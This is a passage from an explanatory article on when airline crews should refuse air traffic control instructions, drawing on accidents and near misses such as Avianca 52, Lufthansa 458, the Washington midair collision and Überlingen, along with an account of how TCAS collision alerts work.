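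The approach controller then proposed sending the aircraft 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked whether the crew could do that with the fuel they had. The first officer replied, "I guess so", and thanked the controller. Six minutes later the engines began to fail, and even then the first officer asked for "priority".

The word "priority" may have come from his training. Boeing's bulletins advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. Controllers testified that "priority" didn't require any specific response, but that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan-Pan" or "emergency".

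The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for failing to manage their fuel and communicate the emergency. It also cited poor management of the traffic flow and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. It found that the controllers had acted properly given what the crew had told them, but was concerned that they had attached no significance to the word "priority", which their handbook defined as precedence by urgency or importance.

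That judgement seems generous to the controllers. The crew had told one controller that it couldn't reach its alternate and two others that it was running out of fuel. Today's FAA rules require controllers to handle a situation as an emergency if they believe it is one, even if the pilot hasn't used the right words. But the controller still has to recognise the emergency, and the first officer's polite answers made that harder.

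The NTSB concluded that fuel was already critically low when the aircraft left the hold at 8:47, and that the crew should have declared an emergency then. They did not do so while help was still possible, and by the time of the go-around, 36 minutes later, the crash may have been inevitable.

### Lufthansa 458: a refusal that cost two hours

On 16 October 2023, a Lufthansa Airbus A350 from Munich reached San Francisco at night, in good weather. Controllers there were using visual approaches, in which pilots fly to the runway by sight and controllers can ask them to keep their own distance from other aircraft. The crew said that company procedures didn't allow them to do this at night, and asked for an instrument approach.

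According to *US Visual Approaches*, an analysis by the pilots Gries and Spencer for the flight-operations group OPSGROUP, the controller warned the crew to expect a long delay and put them in a hold. After 20 minutes, the controller said it would be another ten. Fourteen minutes after that, the crew said they would have to declare a fuel emergency if they couldn't land soon. The controller asked for their diversion airport, which was Oakland. When the pilot asked what the problem was, the controller replied, "I can't have this conversation with you."

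According to *A Lufthansa A350's Frustrating Oakland Diversion*, on the travel blog One Mile at a Time, the controller then quoted a further delay of 10 to 15 minutes, and the crew chose to divert. They landed at Oakland at 9:43 pm and reached San Francisco at 11:55.

Everyone arrived safely, but the refusal delayed the passengers by a little over two hours, added to the airline's expenses, and gave the crew an extra take-off and landing at the end of a 12-hour flight. Gries and Spencer fault the controller for announcing a ten-minute delay and then exceeding it. A crew that trusted the estimate could have used up its diversion fuel while waiting and ended up in a real emergency. Avianca's crew may have made that mistake. The Lufthansa crew diverted while they still had enough fuel to reach Oakland.

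The controller was constrained too, because San Francisco's two parallel landing runways are only 750 feet apart. According to Gries and Spencer, the airport can land up to 56 aircraft an hour with visual approaches, but only 28 to 36 when the weather rules them out. An aircraft that needs an instrument approach requires a larger gap in the stream of arrivals, so every aircraft behind it has to wait a little longer or fly a little further.

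Gries and Spencer ask whether controllers could really not have found an extra two or three nautical miles of spacing in more than half an hour. At a typical approach speed, three miles is a little over a minute of flying. Delaying each aircraft behind by a minute would have been worthwhile to avoid the diversion, but the controller would have had to start making the gap well before the A350 reached the runway. Some commenters on the article defended the controller for this reason. One, who wrote as a controller, thought the crew should have asked for an instrument approach when they first called approach control, while there was still time to rearrange the aircraft, but said he wouldn't have diverted them.

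It isn't clear how early the crew objected. According to Gries and Spencer, the crew did so when the controller told them to *expect* a visual approach; according to One Mile at a Time, it was when the controller cleared them for one. The timing matters because a controller has time to plan around a refusal made 100 miles out, but has few options except a hold if the crew refuses close to the airport.

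At a busy airport, a tower may ask a pilot to fly a short, steep approach to fit the aircraft in ahead of other traffic, as FLYING explains. If the pilot refuses, the controller may have to send the aircraft ten miles out to join the back of the queue. The pilot should still refuse an approach that they can't fly safely.

### Why pilots accept instructions they doubt

Much of the evidence here is training material, which shows what instructors worry about but not how often it happens. Brown's column reports a survey that asked pilots what they would do if a controller told them to do something they weren't comfortable with. Of the respondents, 97.5% would say "unable" and 2.5% would comply because the request came from a controller. Brown doesn't give the number of respondents, and saying "unable" is easier in a survey than to a controller waiting for a reply. By contrast, *Every pilot's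 power word*, another AOPA training article, gives the impression that surprisingly many pilots seem unable to use the word.

Inexperience and time pressure can be enough to keep a pilot from refusing a clearance. The FAA's training script reconstructs a real event in which a newly qualified private pilot was taxiing out on an autumn evening. The controller had told the pilot to expect a wait of three to five minutes, which the pilot planned to use to finish preparing. Instead, the controller cleared the pilot for take-off as soon as the aircraft reached the runway, restricted which way to turn, and warned of an approaching medical flight. The pilot felt rushed but accepted, then turned the wrong way onto the runway, began the take-off run without enough runway ahead to reach a safe take-off speed, and ran off the end onto the grass.

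The instruction would have been safe for a pilot who was ready. To refuse it, the pilot only had to say "unable", which would probably have meant a few minutes' wait.

Fear of punishment is harder to establish. One question in the Avianca investigation was whether pilots who need emergency help say "priority" because they fear a violation or a written report. FAA officials answered that a pilot who declares an emergency may face questions and must write a report, but wouldn't face unwarranted action. A pilot who isn't sure the situation is bad enough might still worry that the FAA would consider action warranted. The NTSB didn't find that this fear had influenced the Avianca crew.

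The consequences of one refusal can also make other crews reluctant to refuse. The FAA has advised airlines that pilots should say "unable" whenever they judge that complying may reduce safety, but Gries and Spencer worry that crews who know what happened to Lufthansa 458 will hesitate to decline a visual approach.

Language and deference probably both affected Avianca's first officer. A foreign airline captain told the NTSB's hearing about pilots who fly into the United States with "200-word vocabularies", and such pilots have to rely heavily on the few words they know. The first officer also agreed to a 15-mile detour that he had strong reasons to refuse. The controller had asked whether the plan was fine, which is an easy question to say yes to, especially for a junior pilot speaking a second language. He answered "I guess so". If the controller had asked how many minutes of fuel were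 left, it would have been much harder to give such a vague answer.

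## How an instruction becomes unsafe

Crews can refuse only the instructions they recognise as dangerous, and some are much harder to recognise than others. A few are dangerous when the controller issues them. Others become dangerous while the crew are carrying them out, and others are safe as spoken but reach the cockpit garbled or with words missing.

### Wrong, overtaken or misheard

An instruction is *unsafe when issued* if following it at once, exactly as spoken, puts the aircraft in danger. To catch it, somebody has to know something that the controller doesn't know or has forgotten.

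An instruction is *overtaken by events* if it was safe when the controller gave it but a later change has made it unsafe. Landing clearances are especially prone to this because they stay in force for minutes. Phelps's *New Info On Citation Go-Around At San Diego Int'l Airport* describes a Citation business jet that was cleared to land from five miles out in August 2023. The controller then told a Southwest Boeing 737 to line up on the same runway and wait. As the Citation got closer, its crew called to confirm their clearance, but the controller was talking to another aircraft and the call didn't get through. They asked again, and the controller urgently told them to go around. The FAA estimated that the Citation passed within 100 feet of the 737.

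One mistake can produce both kinds of unsafe instruction. In April 2024 a controller at New York's Kennedy airport cleared a Swiss Airbus A330 for take-off, and shortly afterwards another controller cleared four airliners to cross the same runway. The crossing clearances were unsafe when issued, and they made the take-off clearance, which had been safe, unsafe too. According to the NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California* (2024), the Swiss crew saw the traffic and abandoned the take-off.

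An instruction is *misheard or cut off* if the controller said something safe and the crew received something else. Readbacks are meant to catch this, but they depend on the same radio. When two people transmit on a frequency at once, either message can be lost without its sender knowing. The FAA issued a standard in 1994 for radios that prevent such blocking. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that only one manufacturer has ever won approval for a design.

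### What the controller can't see

The crew's chance of catching an unsafe instruction depends on the hazard, however the instruction became unsafe. For each hazard, there is usually a number that determines whether the instruction is still safe.

| Hazard | What the controller may not know | What the crew can see | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Whether the crew's altimeters are set correctly | The ground in clear weather; a terrain display; the radio altimeter | True height above the ground |
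| Weather and icing | Turbulence, hail, ice on the wings | Cloud ahead, on-board radar, ice, falling airspeed | Miles to the storm; minutes spent in ice |
| Wake turbulence | Where the wake has drifted | The aircraft ahead, and whether its path is above or below them | Distance behind, height relative to its path, difference in weight |
| Aircraft performance | Weight, runway needed, how steeply the aircraft can descend | Their own calculations | Feet to lose per mile; runway length |
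| Occupied runway | A vehicle in the wrong place, or a clearance the controller has forgotten | The runway; other calls on the frequency | Seconds until the aircraft reaches the obstruction |
| Fuel | How many minutes are left | The gauges | Minutes above the reserve |
| Other traffic | Whether a pilot who reports traffic "in sight" is looking at the right aircraft | Lights; a traffic display | Seconds until the aircraft are closest |

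Unlike the other factors, running low on fuel eventually makes almost any instruction unsafe. This happened to Avianca 52, whose delays would each have been reasonable for an aircraft with full tanks.

### Terrain: a wrong number over Paris

An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so the crew must set it to the local pressure, which controllers give them by radio. Near the ground, an error of one hectopascal (a unit of pressure) in this setting shifts the reading by about 28 feet.

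On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 from Stockholm was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in cloud and rain. The controller gave the crew a pressure of 1011 hectopascals when the true figure was 1001, and the crew read back 1011. As a result, their altimeters read about 280 feet too high.

On many approaches this error would have mattered less, because the aircraft follows a radio beam down to the runway whatever its altimeters show. The beam was out of service that day, so the crew were flying an approach in which the aircraft calculates its descent path from the altimeters. The path was therefore 280 feet too low, but their instruments showed them exactly on it. A warning system on the ground alerted the controller, who asked the crew whether they could see the runway. They couldn't, and they climbed away at what they thought was the minimum height. The BEA, France's accident investigation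 bureau, found that the aircraft had come within 6 feet of the ground, nearly a mile short of the runway.

This instruction was unsafe when issued, but it was hard to refuse because nothing about it looked odd, since 1001 and 1011 are both ordinary pressures. The crew could have caught the error by comparing the controller's figure with the correct one in the airport's recorded weather broadcast. A heading towards a mountain in clear air is much easier to refuse.

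### Weather, ice and wake

The crew usually have a better view of the weather than the controller, but a safe heading can become unsafe within minutes. The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm, and a jet at 450 knots covers that distance in less than three minutes. A heading toward a distant storm may be acceptable when the controller assigns it, on the understanding that a turn will follow. If the frequency is busy and the turn hasn't come two minutes later, the crew may have to refuse to stay on that heading.

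Ice builds up more slowly, so there may be no obvious moment to object. On 31 October 1994, controllers held an American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, at 10,000 feet for about half an hour because of delays at Chicago. Holds are routine, but the aircraft was flying in and out of freezing drizzle, and a ridge of ice formed on the wings behind the inflatable strips meant to break ice off. As the crew began to descend, the aircraft rolled out of control and crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. The crew had noticed the ice but hadn't asked to leave the hold. They probably didn't know how dangerous it was, since investigators worked out the effect of the ridge only after the accident.

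Neither the crew nor the controller can see wake turbulence. Each wing leaves a spinning tube of air behind it, strongest when the aircraft is heavy and slow, that sinks at several hundred feet a minute and drifts with the wind. Controllers allow for this by keeping aircraft a fixed distance apart, based on the weights of both. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft takes 77 seconds to fly three miles, long enough for the wake to sink a few hundred feet. A crew slightly above the path of the aircraft ahead will therefore probably miss its wake, while a crew the same distance behind but a little below the path may fly into it. The controller's screen shows both aircraft's heights, but the crew are better placed to judge whether to go higher, fall back or ask for more room.

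### Performance: a descent that doesn't fit

Suppose a jet is cruising at 35,000 feet with a ground speed of 450 knots, and the controller tells the crew to cross a point 40 nautical miles ahead at 10,000 feet.

- Height to lose: 35,000 − 10,000 = 25,000 feet
- Time available: 40 ÷ 450 of an hour, or 5.3 minutes
- Rate of descent needed: 25,000 ÷ 5.3, or about 4,700 feet a minute

Airliners normally descend at about 3 degrees, losing about 320 feet per nautical mile. This clearance requires a descent of 625 feet per mile, nearly twice as steep. At 3 degrees, the crew would need about 79 miles.

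Slowing down doesn't solve the problem. At 360 knots the crew would have 6.7 minutes and would need to descend at only 3,750 feet a minute, but they would still have to lose 625 feet in every mile. Slowing also takes distance, because a jet that is descending steeply tends to speed up. In the United States the crew generally have to slow to 250 knots before going below 10,000 feet, which uses part of the 40 miles. A tailwind makes the descent harder. Crews can raise panels on the wings (speed brakes) to descend more steeply, but doubling the angle would be difficult.

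The same clearance would have been routine if the controller had given it 80 miles out. Perhaps the controller had to wait for traffic below to pass, and by then the jet had flown half the distance. The controller may not notice that the clearance has become harder to meet, particularly if a lighter or slower type of aircraft made the same crossing ten minutes earlier.

An aircraft descending at the normal angle loses about 12,700 feet in forty miles. A crew that works this out at once can say "unable" and offer to cross the point at 23,000 feet. If the crew instead accepts the instruction without checking, they will arrive thousands of feet too high, possibly in the path of whatever the restriction was meant to keep them away from.

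Runway length can make an instruction unsafe in the same way. The NTSB safety alert *Circling Approaches* describes a business jet arriving at Truckee, California. The crew had planned a straight-in approach to runway 11, but a controller told them to expect runway 20, and they accepted. They later realised that runway 20 was too short for them and asked to circle to runway 11. In a circling approach, the crew line up with one runway and then manoeuvre by eye, at low height, to land on another. They overshot the turn, lost control and crashed, killing all six people on board.

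The controller offered a runway that was unsuitable for that aircraft on that day, but had no means of knowing this. The crew realised it was unsuitable after accepting it, and instead chose a difficult manoeuvre close to the ground in poor visibility. The NTSB notes that they could have asked for the approach they had originally planned.

### Runways that are no longer clear

Runway conflicts leave the least time to react. To keep traffic moving, a controller may clear an aircraft to land while others are still on the runway or crossing it. This works as long as the controller remembers every aircraft and each one moves when expected.

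On 29 May 2024, a King Air, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had clearance to land on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National airport. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, it was nine-tenths of a mile from landing when the controller cleared an American Airlines A319 to take off on runway 1, which crosses runway 33. The controller warned the A319's crew about an aircraft four miles out on the approach to runway 1, but the report mentions no warning to them about the King Air.

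Twenty-nine seconds later, an alarm went off in the tower from a surveillance system that tracks aircraft on and near the runways and predicts collisions. Within four seconds, the controller had cancelled the take-off and told the King Air to go around. Six seconds after that, the A319's crew reported that they were stopping. Ten seconds later, the King Air's crew replied that they could not go around because they had already landed.

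The take-off clearance was unsafe when issued. The instruction to go around was correct, but it became too late to follow, probably before the controller had finished speaking, because a King Air covers nine-tenths of a mile in roughly half a minute. The A319's crew prevented a collision by stopping. If the correction had depended on the King Air alone, it would have failed through no fault of that aircraft's crew.

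Beyond a certain speed, a crew taking off also no longer has enough runway left to stop. At Kennedy in January 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway without clearance while a Delta 737 was accelerating along it. The same kind of tower alarm sounded, and the NTSB found that the controller cancelled the Delta take-off five seconds later. It also found that the 737 had reached 121 miles per hour (about 105 knots) before it slowed. At that speed, the aircraft still had enough runway left to stop.

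On the night of 22 March 2026, a controller at New York's LaGuardia airport cleared a fire truck to cross the runway on which an Air Canada Express regional jet was about to land. The controller then told the truck to stop, but too late. The jet hit the truck, and both of the jet's pilots died. Their landing clearance was safe until the truck moved. To refuse it, they would have had to see the truck in the dark, realise that it wasn't going to stop, and start a climb in the last seconds before touchdown, when the pilot flying is concentrating on the landing.

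Three months later, a crew at Boston had more warning. On 20 June 2026, a controller cleared Delta flight 2351, an A319, to land on runway 33L. An American Airlines 737 was to take off from a runway that crosses it. CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that a false warning light slowed the 737's take-off and that the controller became confused. The aircraft, carrying 318 people in total, came within 670 feet of each other before the Delta flight climbed away.

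It isn't clear who decided on the go-around. Nitzberg (2026), in *FAA investigates after incoming plane executes go-around*, quotes an FAA statement that the crew "executed a go-around" because of the departing aircraft. According to KTVU's *FAA probes near-miss between Delta, American Airlines flights in Boston* (2026), an airline spokesperson said the crew had coordinated it with controllers. Under these accounts, either the crew or the controllers could have seen the danger first.

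The delay in taking off matters more than who spoke first. A gap in traffic big enough for an immediate take-off may be too small for one that begins twenty seconds late, and a crew dealing with a warning light have no particular reason to think about an aircraft landing on another runway.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

Eight months after the King Air incident, an airliner landing on runway 33 at the same airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001. All three kinds of unsafe instruction played some part in it.

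The airliner was PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet flying from Wichita for American Airlines. It was approaching from the south to land on runway 1, the airport's main runway, which also handled departures. Tower controllers wanted four miles between arrivals to fit departures in between. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), nine of the 16 aircraft that had landed since 8:15 pm were spaced closer than that. Controllers made room by asking a crew every few arrivals to circle to runway 33, which is about 2,000 feet shorter.

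Staff had seen the underlying problem for years. In 2023 the facility that feeds arrivals to the tower asked to cut the hourly arrival rate from 36 to 32 when aircraft were landing on runway 1 in good weather. District managers replied that the request was "too political".

At about 8:43 pm, the controller asked the crew just ahead of flight 5342 whether they could take runway 33, and they declined. Seconds later, flight 5342 came on the frequency and he asked its crew the same thing. The captain checked that the first officer had "the numbers", meaning the landing performance for the shorter runway. The captain said, "I really don't want to", then decided it was fine because the numbers worked. The first officer accepted, and the controller cleared them to circle and land.

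Crews did not have to agree to this, and the reply from the crew ahead shows that refusing was ordinary. The captain gave no reason for the reluctance on the cockpit recording.

The controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. The tower's procedures called for a separate helicopter controller until 9:30 pm on weekdays but let the supervisor combine the jobs, and the NTSB found that enough people were on duty to split them. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. The airline and helicopter crews could all hear the controller, but they used different frequencies, so neither group could hear the other's transmissions.

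One of those helicopters was an Army Black Hawk, call sign PAT25, whose pilot was flying an annual evaluation with night vision goggles, supervised by an instructor. It was heading south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33, where the route's ceiling was 200 feet. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within permitted tolerances, so the crew likely thought they were below the limit when they were above it.

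Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter, PAT25, about a CRJ near the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, "circling" to runway 33. Radio interference removed the word "circling", so the helicopter crew heard only that the jet was "for runway three three". The instructor answered almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved.

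The jet was then 6.5 miles away, one of five aircraft lined up in the dark to the south. Through the goggles they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. Homendy told Congress that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. The word "circling" would have warned him that the jet was going to leave the line and cross the river in front of him. Without it, he had to work that out from the runway number, and only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south in the previous year had landed on runway 33.

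The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, although the rules required him to if the two were converging. He said afterwards that he had meant to tell them, but thought the jet would land before the helicopter arrived.

A conflict alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, the controller asked PAT25 whether it had the CRJ in sight, and then said, "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J." One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit button for eight-tenths of a second while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The helicopter's instructor said again that he had the CRJ in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The two aircraft were less than a mile apart.

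Six seconds before impact, the instructor told the pilot to come left, saying he thought that was why the controller was asking. Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from the aircraft approaching runway 1, but would not have helped it avoid the jet turning towards it from the left. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about a second before the two aircraft collided at a height of 278 feet.

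"Pass behind that C-R-J" was a safe instruction, but the NTSB doesn't think its loss fully explains the collision. The controller was required to issue a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an immediate turn, climb or descent, which could have let either crew avoid the collision. He was very busy, and asking whether the pilot could see the traffic took less thought. The alarm was also familiar to him, as it was audible behind 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident.

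The board put most weight on decisions others had made long before that evening. Its probable cause starts with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review that route, and a system that relied too heavily on pilots keeping apart by eye. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It does not list the Flight 5342 crew's decision to accept runway 33 as a cause.

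### What "traffic in sight" is worth

Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep the jet and the helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Once the helicopter crew took responsibility for staying clear of the jet, no minimum distance applied. A former operations manager at the tower said controllers there relied on visual separation "99% of the time" to separate helicopters from aeroplanes.

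Relying on pilots to see and avoid each other is a weak method even when everyone is trying hard. Two aircraft on a collision course barely move in each other's windows, and the human eye notices movement far more readily than a stationary dot. At night, the other aircraft may also look like one of thousands of city lights. Pilots spend only about a third of their time looking outside, and less when they are busy. One study that Homendy cites modelled two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot had spotted the other aircraft didn't reach 85 per cent until 12 seconds before the collision. The two aircraft over the Potomac were closing at about 200 knots in the dark.

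Visual separation also gave helicopter pilots a reason to answer too quickly. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes asked for it 15 to 20 seconds before he saw the traffic, because otherwise he might have to stop and hold. He assumed that other pilots did the same. The NTSB chairwoman's analysis treats the fast reply from the instructor on the accident flight as a sign of the same habit. If that is right, the controller relied on that reply even though the crew had not yet seen the traffic.

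When a pilot refuses an instruction by saying "unable," the controller has to find another solution. Saying "traffic in sight" has nearly the opposite effect, because it relieves the controller of the problem, and a controller with 12 aircraft will naturally turn to the next one.

The NTSB (2026) made 50 recommendations. It asked the FAA for scenario-based training on the limits of visual separation, equipment that warns of blocked transmissions, and collision alerts that work closer to the ground. The FAA had already closed that stretch of the helicopter route in March 2025.

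### Would a refusal have helped?

If flight 5342 had declined runway 33, as the crew ahead of it did, it would have continued to runway 1 and almost certainly landed safely. The captain was reluctant at first, but nothing on the recording connects that reluctance with helicopters, and the crew had no way of knowing that one would be under their approach four minutes later. The outcome therefore doesn't show that the captain should have trusted that reluctance. The crew's charts didn't show the helicopter routes. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport. Two had never heard of the routes, and only one knew where they ran and how high.

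In considering the offer, the captain correctly judged whether the aircraft could stop on a shorter runway, which was the hazard a crew could assess. Refusing would have saved everyone, but only by luck. A rule that crews should decline whatever makes them uneasy might well be a good one, since refusing causes little disruption when the controller has an easy alternative. But this accident is poor evidence for such a rule, because the captain's unease may have been only about the extra work of a circling approach at night.

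The helicopter crew had a better opportunity. The instructor was looking at several lights and couldn't tell which was a CRJ. If he had said he didn't have the traffic in sight, the controller couldn't have approved visual separation on his word and would have had to hold the helicopter or keep the two aircraft apart another way. Coast Guard crews told investigators that the tower commonly held helicopters or refused them the route when runway 33 was in use, and Air Force crews said they sometimes chose to hold without being asked.

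The instructor could have made that refusal without knowing the jet's path, by admitting he was in doubt. But he may not have felt any doubt. He was expecting traffic for runway 1, he could see traffic for runway 1, and the word that might have unsettled him hadn't come through.

In the last 20 seconds, the only cue the jet's crew got from their own aircraft was an alert from TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, which announced "Traffic. Traffic." when the helicopter was about a mile ahead. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and under their airline's manual, they were to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. They may also have heard the controller ask the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight and then approve visual separation, which would have suggested that somebody else was keeping the aircraft apart. TCAS gives no order to climb or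 descend so close to the ground. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give such orders at lower heights cut the risk of this collision by more than 90 per cent.

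## When a collision alarm contradicts the controller

Near the ground, TCAS only warns. Higher up it also issues orders, called resolution advisories, without any information about what the controller has told the crew. An advisory can therefore contradict an instruction that the crew accepted seconds earlier, and the crew must then follow the advisory. Airliners had carried TCAS for years before a near miss over Japan and a collision over Germany led to rules that made this clear.

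### From radio signal to order

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces TCAS to two mid-air collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. After those accidents, the United States required large aircraft to carry a system that works in parallel with air traffic control and guides the crew directly.

TCAS finds other aircraft by interrogating their transponders. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive and uses a directional antenna to estimate a rough bearing. It interrogates every five seconds, or every second once the other aircraft becomes a possible threat. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

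TCAS uses successive transponder replies to calculate how fast two aircraft are closing and how long until they are closest, assuming both keep their current speed and direction. Time is a better trigger than distance because five miles is plenty when one aircraft is slowly overtaking another but very little when they are meeting head-on.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident bureau (BFU), covers the collision near Überlingen and gives the alarm thresholds above 20,000 feet. If two aircraft are going to pass too close in height, a traffic alert sounds about 48 seconds before their closest approach. The crew hear "Traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but they shouldn't manoeuvre yet. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds.

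TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming in both that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed at a steady rate. It picks the direction that leaves the larger gap at closest approach, then selects the gentlest order in that direction that still gives an adequate gap. In an example from Katz and colleagues, an adequate gap is 400 feet. The order may be not to climb or, if that isn't enough, to descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

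If each aircraft's TCAS chose its order independently, both might order a descent. To prevent this, the TCAS on the aircraft with the lower transponder address (an identification number) chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second aircraft's TCAS must then choose a compatible order, and the controller has no part in this exchange.

The crew hear "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and a green band on the vertical speed indicator shows the rate they need. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. If the gap between the aircraft still looks too small, the crew hear "Increase climb" or "Increase descent", which calls for 2,500 feet a minute and a reaction within 2.5 seconds. Once the danger has passed, they hear "Clear of conflict" and return to their clearance.

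TCAS stops issuing advisories close to the ground, where a descent could be more dangerous than the traffic. According to the Tupolev manual that the BFU quotes, the limit is 900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one. The Washington collision happened well below both limits.

### A closing speed of 710 knots

Suppose two airliners at the same height are closing at 710 knots, or about 1,200 feet every second.

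- Traffic alert at 9.94 nautical miles: 9.94 ÷ 710 of an hour, or 50 seconds before they meet
- Resolution advisory at 7.11 miles: 7.11 ÷ 710 of an hour, or 36 seconds
- Time left after a five-second reaction: 31 seconds
- Height gained or lost at 1,500 feet a minute: about 740 feet, allowing three seconds to build up to that rate

If one crew climb and the other descend, they pass nearly 1,500 feet apart. If one crew do nothing, the gap is about 740 feet, which is uncomfortable but safe. If both climb or both descend at the same rate, there is no gap.

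These are the real distances and the approximate closing speed from Überlingen.

### Japan, 31 January 2001

A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people on board was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. A DC-10 of the same airline, carrying 250, was cruising at 37,000. A trainee controller who was also handling ten other flights meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead.

TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew instead followed the controller's instruction to descend, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The trainee noticed that the DC-10 seemed to be staying level and told it to turn right, but the message didn't get through. The supervisor then ordered "JAL 957" to climb, but no flight with that number was in the air. The 747 was flight 907 and the DC-10 was flight 958.

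The 747's crew saw the DC-10 at the last moment and swerved, passing within about 135 metres of it. The manoeuvre threw passengers, flight attendants and drinks carts into the ceiling and injured 100 people.

In a report published in July 2002, Japanese investigators asked ICAO to make clear that collision alarm advisories always take precedence over controllers' instructions. The Überlingen collision happened on 1 July.

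### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On a dark, clear night, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels at the same altitude, on a path that crossed the Tupolev's at right angles near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes.

The controller's colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had switched off the visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't realise it was off. The technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, so he had to work a second screen on a second frequency, and the backup telephone failed when he tried to call the airport.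 Controllers at Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their screens and tried eleven times to telephone him.

The controller had until 21:33:49 UTC to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend if the aircraft were to stay 1,000 feet apart. He gave the instruction a minute after that.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | A traffic alert sounds in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
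| 21:34:56 | He finishes, and the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | A co-pilot in the Tupolev says, "It says climb." The instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down" |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it |
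| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. "It says climb!" the co-pilot repeats |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The two aircraft collided, killing everyone on board, because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had flown their first TCAS advisories accurately. The controller's plan would probably have worked too. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

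TCAS could reverse an advisory during a manoeuvre, but only if the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. These two descended within 100 feet of each other's altitude, so the condition was never met. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, which could have saved both aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

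### Why each of them thought he was right

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for a minute and a half and expected to have to avoid it. The controller told them to descend because of crossing traffic, and the order sounded urgent. The aircraft was already descending when TCAS issued its advisory. The controller then repeated the order and added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made going below it seem the obvious choice.

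The instructor's training also favoured following the controller. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the main means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, and its table of responses was headed "recommendation". But it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The crew had never trained in a simulator that could reproduce the conflict, and neither of the two pilots at the controls had ever received a real advisory. The man who twice pointed out TCAS's order to climb had no official duties on that flight and sat behind the others. The BFU describes a steep gradient of authority in the cockpit and thinks he probably had the better understanding of TCAS.

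The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any orders because his screen didn't display them. He saw the Tupolev start down, thought the problem was solved, and turned to the Airbus, whose crew had already called twice. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent didn't show until 21:35:24. The Boeing's report might have alerted him, but its two pilots began speaking at the same time and garbled the start, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was on their right when it was on their left, so the instructor probably spent his last seconds looking for it on the wrong side.

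The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the two immediate causes. It also faulted the Swiss air navigation company for letting one controller work alone at night, and ICAO and the national authorities for introducing TCAS with incomplete and partly contradictory rules. It found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

### Follow the advisory, and never go against it

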